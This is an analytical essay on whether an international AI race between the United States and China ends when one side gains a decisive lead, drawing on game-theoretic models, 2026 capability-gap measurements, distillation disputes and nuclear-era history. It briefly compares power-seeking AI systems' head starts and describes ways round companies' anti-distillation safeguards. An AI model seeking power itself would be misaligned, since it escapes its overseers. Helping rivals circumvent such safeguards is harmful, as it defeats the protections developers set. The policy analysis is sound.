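# Does an International AI Race Continue After One Country Gains a Decisive Lead?

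## What is a decisive lead, and what would end an AI race?

In an AI race between states, governments and the companies that work under them compete to build more capable artificial intelligence sooner than a rival. Writers on the subject mostly have the United States and China in mind. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work, because the first state to have it might gain an overwhelming military advantage. The state with the more capable AI is the leader, and the state behind it is the laggard. In a tight race the laggard is only weeks or months behind.

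People often argue that an international AI race ends once the leader is far enough ahead, because the laggard will see no point in continuing and the leader will see no need to rush. Whether this is right depends first on what "ahead" means.

### Time, capability and power

The time lead is the number of months the laggard needs to reach what the leader can do today. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the laggard's at the same moment. Power is the ability to make a rival accept what it would otherwise refuse, and a state can be ahead in both time and capability without having it.

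When progress accelerates, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even as its lead in time shrinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the stretch from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, on an index from 0 to 1. At full speed the stretch takes 18 months, but the leader spends about 15 of them reaching the halfway mark and only about 3 on the rest. A laggard six months behind at the start is therefore about 0.06 of the index behind, while one that follows the same path three months behind at the finish is half the index behind. The time lead has halved, but the capability gap has grown more than eightfold. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for real countries, but with any technology that accelerates, a given lead in time will become a larger gap in capability.

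Knowing that a country is six months behind does not tell you how long the leader could pause and stay ahead. Gan separates the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop advancing and still be ahead). In the scenario, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. The laggard advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances by publication, imitation, hiring, theft or copying of model outputs. If the leader halts, the laggard has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it closes in.

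### When an advantage is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a leader having technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz in an essay on the forum LessWrong. A lead is decisive if the leader could use it to gain such an advantage.

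This is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to impose the political outcomes it wanted. Lesser advantages would also matter a great deal. A leader might win a war with heavy losses, or bargain from a much stronger position without being able to dictate terms. A laggard would then still have something to defend, and so a reason to keep competing. The bar also changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

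*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. First, military capability would have to increase suddenly, because a gradual increase gives other states time to build their own systems or to interfere. Second, the leader would have to be able to neutralise nuclear deterrents, because a state that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation is not at the leader's mercy. The Industrial Revolution lends some support to the first condition. A few nations pulled far ahead of the rest, but, according to AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, there were always several of them and they kept each other in check.

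Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends largely on conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn a more capable AI into military, economic or political power that a rival cannot resist. A two-year lead could be decisive if conversion takes one year, but probably not if it takes five. For AI systems that seek power themselves, *The Polarity Problem* similarly compares how fast the first system gains power with its head start over the next. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Whether a lead of only months could ever be decisive is disputed.

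### Four ways a race can end

The lagging country may stop trying to compete, either by leaving frontier AI development altogether or by settling for adopting what others invent. A competitor's tendency to cut its effort or drop out when it is far behind is called the discouragement effect.

The leader may slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who advocates a large American lead, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment to get safety right. The other side may keep racing, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race or pause. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway,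 while the laggard sees an opportunity and keeps racing.

The two countries may end a race by agreeing to stop or slow down, with some means of checking each other's compliance. They could do this without either having a large lead, and an agreement between near-equals would not be evidence of how large leads affect a race.

Finally, the leader may make the laggard unable to compete, even if the laggard still wants to race as much as ever. The mildest form of this is denial. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. A leader with enough power could go further and force the laggard to stop.

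Of the ways a race could end, only giving up and easing off could result from the size of the lead alone. An agreement requires two willing governments, and disabling a rival requires a deliberate and possibly dangerous act by the leader.

### The argument that a large lead ends the race

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If the lead is large enough, the leader is certain to win.
2. A certain winner need not hurry, since haste costs money and safety and buys nothing.
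3. A certain loser need not try, since effort costs money and safety and changes nothing.
4. So neither side has a reason to race, and the race ends.

A decisive lead removes the need to hurry only if the leader would still be certain to win after slowing down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar assumption in politics. It lists, among the premises of a doctrine of winning first and fixing problems later, the belief that a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.

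A lead of a few months does not make winning certain, because it may run out before the leader has turned it into anything its rival cannot resist. Neither side knows the true size of the lead, either. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a developer's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. If that lag is about as long as the lead, the side that appears to be behind may be level, and a state that thinks it might be level has a strong reason to keep trying. The leader may also lose a short lead as soon as it slows down, so a leading developer in a tight contest may find it impossible to pause, as Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Aschenbrenner, who wants to win the race, agrees in *Situational Awareness* that a two-month lead leaves no room for safety, though he thinks a two-year lead would.

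### Best response, equilibrium and enmity

Game theory gives a way to check such claims. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Gan gives an example in which two countries each choose whether to pause or advance. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

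| | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the laggard pauses, the leader gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If the laggard advances, the leader gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. The leader does better by advancing in either case, and so does the laggard, because the payoffs are symmetrical. The only equilibrium is for both to advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 each would get from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which being ahead makes no difference, so a large lead could end the race only if it changed these payoffs.

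Gan gives each country 1 unit for surviving. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A lone advance is therefore worth 80% of 5 units, minus a development cost of 0.8, which makes 3.2. If control is worth 1 unit instead of 4 and nothing else changes, a joint pause is worth 1.15, advancing alone 0.8, pausing while the other advances 0.6, and a joint race 0.1. Pausing is then the best response to whatever the other country does, even though the technology is just as dangerous.

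The driver here is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) call enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, a team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if a disaster strikes everyone, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster. In the table, a country that survives without control keeps 1 unit out of 5, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8 before costs. In the altered version it keeps 1 out of 2, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes high enmity in plainer terms: officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

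Even hostile states may choose not to race, however. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence carries such risks of war and loss of control that a state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other side to do the same. If it expected the other side to race, its best response would still be to race. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on trust.

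Armstrong and colleagues also consider the size of the lead. In their model, each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI avoids disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Suppose everyone knows the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the laggard must drop its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake.

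With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.8 or more allows complete safety, and the argument that the race would end holds. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The leader is certain to win in both cases, but with the smaller lead it must give up most of its precautions to do so. Roussel and colleagues, who let states count a catastrophe as worse than defeat, likewise find that both states are most strongly drawn to race when they are nearly level.

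### Races with and without a finish line

All of this assumes that an AI race can be won. In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite from indefinite races. A definite race has a clear finish line, positions before the finish matter little, and the result is irreversible. A marathon is one, and they think founding a Moon colony would be another. An indefinite race has no finish line, relative position matters throughout, and either side can later reverse a win or a loss. Their examples are two hikers fleeing a bear, each of whom needs only to stay ahead of the other, and the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. They consider AI an indefinite race and conclude that the United States must stay ahead throughout, because even a temporary Chinese advantage might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan.

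If they are right, the argument from certainty fails, since nobody can be certain to win a contest that has no end. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, sets a country's security equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Each additional unit of capability then adds one unit of security, however wide the gap. Under this formula, the leader never reaches a point where further progress is worthless, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would give the race an end.

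Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, doubts that an AI race has a finish line. Sam Roggeveen quotes him in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* as saying that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, and that unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States could not keep its monopoly, just as it could not with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first plainly mattered in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War.

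*Information Hazards in AI Races* distinguishes races for a powerful new technology, which may bring a sudden jump in capability, from competitions to build more of the weapons that states already have. The naval race between Britain and Germany had elements of both. Britain launched a new kind of battleship in 1906, and the two countries then competed over how many they had.

Whether cheating benefits the laggard can also depend on this distinction. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while the laggard secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. The laggard has gained nothing by cheating if all that counts is reaching the top first, but it may already have won if it can use its temporary lead.

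## How far apart are the United States and China, and how steady is the gap?

The best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones on every broad measure from 2026. Estimates of the lead ranged from almost nothing to about nine months. The gap changed during the year, but much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

### The measurements

The smallest gap comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings, which Stanford University's annual AI Index uses to compare countries. In March 2026 the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 39 points ahead of the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 (Fortune, 2026). In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had led by more than 300 points. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the index, puts the March lead at 2.7% and considers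 the gap "effectively closed".

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Since January, the best open-weight models have been four months, or eight index points, behind the best closed ones.

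The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model did about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two non-public ones.

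The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the gap only in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Clark (2026) breaks down these results in *Import AI 465*, an issue of his AI newsletter. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro performed between models from August and November 2025. The gap was somewhat longer in simulated attacks on whole networks, which take many steps.

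The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's votes on front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked for working exploits against the software engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in about 20. Both institutes call these results preliminary. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had come out only weeks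 before.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, also combines many tests into an index. Kimi K3 reportedly ranked third on it in July and ninth by September, though a model can fall in such a ranking without getting worse, because rivals release newer ones. By November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This 18-point gap is not comparable with earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added.

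The same article's figure of "up to nine months" is a projection. Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach nine months if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models. Epoch's comparison, the closest thing to a measurement in the article, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

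### Why a small difference in score can mean a lag of many months

A lead of 2.7% and a lag of eight months can both be right. The percentage means little because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the American lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6% with no change in the votes. Only the difference in points is meaningful. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters also choose their own questions, and two unequal models may answer an easy question equally well.

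Test scores have a similar problem near the top of the scale. The following are some of CAISI's results.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (non-public software tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
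| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek looks nearly level on the science questions, but it is more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on the three harder or less public tests at the bottom. To put such results on one scale, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

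GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task about 13 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, a lead of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek solves an easier task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%, so the same difference in capability produces a lead of less than five percentage points.

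The faster the top score rises, the fewer months a given gap in scores represents. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of seven points, less than 5% of GPT-5's score of 150, represents half a year.

The lag in months is less exact than it looks. New models arrive in jumps, and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that an analyst can count back to the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, count back to the one just below, or fit a line through each country's results and compare the lines. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5, which was eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Epoch's margin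 of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between the two countries' scores. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which CAISI also uses to get its eight-month estimate. Even so, a reported change of a month or two could come from the choice of method or from measurement error.

### Unreleased models and open-weight models

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American developers wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing a model, the comparisons understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, for a lead of nine months. The two months are the writer's own estimate, which outsiders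 can't check, but it is plausible that the lead is larger than the comparisons show. The release delay also matters for a race between states, because a government could use a model, or a developer could use it to speed up research, long before the public sees it.

Treating open-weight models as if they stood for China can also distort estimates of the gap. Most Chinese developers publish their best models, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes, and testers can run a published model as they like. But some of the strongest Chinese models are closed. In March the top closed model on Arena led the top open-weight model by 3.3%, according to Stanford HAI (2026). The top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7%, so the best Chinese model that month cannot have been open-weight. The open-weight gap could also understate the national gap, because it would shrink without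 any progress in China if an American company released the best open-weight model.

The leading open-weight models on Epoch's index in early 2026, such as Kimi K2.6, were Chinese. The best Chinese model of any kind must have been at least as good, so China's lag on this index was probably no more than about four months then. The seven-month average that many writers still quote includes the wider gaps of earlier years. If we start from four months instead of seven, ChinaTalk's correction for unreleased models gives a US lead of about six months instead of nine.

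### Chips, rented computing and money

Computing power is the largest American advantage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports that the institute would expect this to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The lead is not larger because each further step in capability requires a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If the relation is roughly logarithmic, each doubling of the American advantage adds only about three months.

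The US advantage rests partly on export controls, which limit the sale of the best chips to China. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that these controls and a shortage of capital both hold Chinese laboratories back. China's own chips do not yet make up for the restricted ones. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT reaches at most 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 reaches 50 when running models. Nvidia's chip also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. China could compensate by linking many weaker chips together, but the speed of the links also matters, and Epoch AI found that Huawei's network for an earlier chip had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Epoch nevertheless saw Chinese hardware catching up. DeepSeek is already moving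 its software to Huawei's chips.

China's abundant electricity helps companies run inefficient chips, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that are in short supply.

Chinese developers have partly got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. In the autumn of 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, says that Zhipu then allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. If the new rules halved the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, the rough figure of three months per doubling suggests that their lag would eventually grow from six months to nine, the number in the November reports. The lag would not grow immediately, because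 the laboratories already have the chips for models in training.

American companies also have far more money. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures in The Next Web (2026). These figures exaggerate the difference because, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) notes, the Chinese government also invests through state funds. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

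### Distillation

Chinese developers trail by less than one might expect, given that they have 16 times less computing power. One reason is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The written-out reasoning behind an answer is especially valuable because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result. The developer still has to build and train a model, but it doesn't have to discover everything that went into the stronger one.

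In February 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, in breach of its restrictions. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. ChinaTalk lists a later campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's coverage of Kimi K3. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tests fit the accusation.

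Tom's Hardware says that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, but it gives no names or details. Anthropic has a commercial interest here and campaigns for tighter export controls. It attributes Chinese laboratories' progress partly to distillation, but also to talent and skill at finding loopholes in the controls.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 of the 13 months of lag that the difference in computing power should produce. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch and others observe, which supports the estimate, but the estimate relies on a few experiments, such as those DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a laggard also gains from other kinds of diffusion and can buy training data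 more cheaply a few months after the leader did. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

This gives American developers a way to lengthen their lead. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and made Claude's reasoning harder to extract, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic said that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI says that its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning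 fell from 54% to under 1%.

These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much data gets out, not how much weaker the rival's next model becomes. ChinaTalk gives several reasons for caution. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions. Developers who use Claude for programming still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, so a rival can test the code, keep what works and train on it without seeing the reasoning. This makes programming the hardest capability to protect, and it may also be the one that helps a laggard most, because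 software makes up most of AI research.

### A tight race, judged differently every few months

In November 2025 CAISI (2025) found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 Stanford declared the gap effectively closed, and about two weeks later CAISI put it at eight months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a July report by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that the performance gap had shrunk to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Axios wrote that Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight", after American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that the gap was six to 12 months. On 9 October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.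 About a month later, news reports described Chinese laboratories as falling behind.

China's lag in months changed less than the headlines suggested. UK AISI's cyber tests and Epoch's index both indicate that it shrank between 2025 and the first half of 2026, to between four and seven months. Epoch's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that it may have grown again by the autumn, but that comparison covers only one pair of models. None of these tests can show whether AI that does its own research will widen the gap.

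The race in 2026 was close by any of these estimates. Even the nine months that ChinaTalk reaches by counting unreleased models, or that Tom's Hardware projects, is well short of the two years that Aschenbrenner thinks would leave room for safety. These estimates are also calendar lags in Gan's sense, so they do not show how long the United States could pause. The evidence on whether the gap is widening or narrowing is much weaker than the evidence on its size. One strong release, a new rule on renting chips or a better defence against copying could change the lag by two or three months, which is as much as half of the lead.

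## What happened in earlier races when one country pulled ahead?

The American lead in AI in 2026 was a matter of months. In four well-known twentieth-century races, one country was years ahead at some point. The United States led Germany and then the Soviet Union in building an atomic bomb, Britain led Germany in battleships, and the United States led the Soviet Union in reaching the Moon. The race to the Moon was the only one in which the leader clearly eased off because it had won. In the atomic race with the Soviet Union, both sides sped up.

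### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

American and British scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. At about the same time, German officials were deciding against a full-scale programme. They thought that a bomb would take an immense effort, which Germany could not manage during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The American lead played no part in their decision, because they did not know that Germany was behind.

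The Americans took more than two years to find this out. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. In November 1944, an American mission found proof in German research papers in Strasbourg. Until then, according to Houghton, American intelligence had believed that the German project was significantly ahead. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts that Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later pointed out that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

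The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany surrendered. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later, on 16 July 1945, and dropped two on Japan in August. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory once the German threat had gone. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

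The Soviet Union gave Groves a further reason. Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling this some 40 years later, but Groves said something similar at a government hearing in 1954, testifying that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge.

By late 1944 the United States had already built most of the factories it needed to make an atomic bomb, so stopping would have saved little. It was also still at war with Japan and saw the Soviet Union as another rival. When a lagging country drops out of a race, the leader loses one reason to continue but may have others.

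### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to August 1949. If a large lead discourages the country behind from competing, this one should have discouraged the Soviet Union.

The bombing of Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to speed up its own atomic project. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises a book by the historian David Holloway, says that Soviet spies had reported on the American project for years. Soviet leaders felt no urgency at the time, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the country waste money. In an edict of 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), which Stalin chaired, put Beria in charge of building a bomb. The edict exempted the new organisation from ordinary financial controls,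 barred outsiders from asking about its work and told Beria to organise more spying on foreign atomic programmes. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like."

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The effort was undoubtedly enormous. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people worked on the programme, many of them prisoners, though the figure is uncertain because the agency knew little about the programme. Spying helped a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a sketch of the American bomb and an account of how to detonate it. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union would otherwise have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Spying therefore shortened the American monopoly by two or three years, but the Soviet Union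 would have ended it anyway.

Holloway argues that Stalin saw the danger in the American monopoly on the atomic bomb more than in the weapon itself, and that a Soviet bomb was the obvious remedy. Until he had one, Stalin tried to stop the United States from benefiting from its advantage. Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Germany and Eastern Europe to show that threats would not work, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

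#### Why the United States could not use its lead

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, including 110 for 1948, but the department's figures are official, and a 2010 US government fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, still refers to them for the early years. Crews also had to assemble the weapons from parts, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. Stalin knew from Fuchs that the Americans had only a handful.

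The United States led the nuclear arms race in 1945 but built only 11 bombs in the next two years. Scientists went home after the war, and the reactors that made plutonium developed faults, but no one in Washington had decided that the race was won. Once better designs were ready and relations with Moscow had worsened, the United States built 43 bombs in 1948 and 123 in 1949.

American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In October 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

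American analysts made this mistake because they assumed that denying the Soviet Union uranium and equipment would hold it back. The United States and Britain had bought up the world's known high-grade uranium ore and restricted exports of equipment. In early 1947 a source reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which was more than known Soviet ore reserves could support. The analysts noticed this, but they concluded that the programme must be going badly instead of doubting their figure for the reserves. In fact, the Soviet Union had been mining lower-grade ore in the Urals since 1946.

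#### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly once international controls were working. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic activities, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto. The United States would then stop making bombs and dispose of its stock. The Soviet Union proposed that all countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

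Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Even after disarmament, American scientists would have kept knowledge of bomb-making that Soviet scientists lacked. Better terms might not have helped. Holloway thinks Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb even if Washington had told him about the project during the war.

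#### Preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use their country's lead before it ran out. Air power theorists reasoned that, since no defence could stop every bomber, it was best to destroy an enemy's bombers before they took off. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes one general: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." The case for acting early was that American superiority could only shrink. In 1950 Time's *War Now?* explained that this was true even if the United States kept building more bombs than the Soviet Union, because a few hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy the centres of American industry. The Soviet Union could therefore end the American advantage without catching up.

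President Truman's government rejected preventive war, and explained why most completely in NSC-68, a strategy paper from April 1950. NSC-68 argued that an atomic attack would do great damage but would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally repugnant. Truman publicly ruled out preventive war in September 1950.

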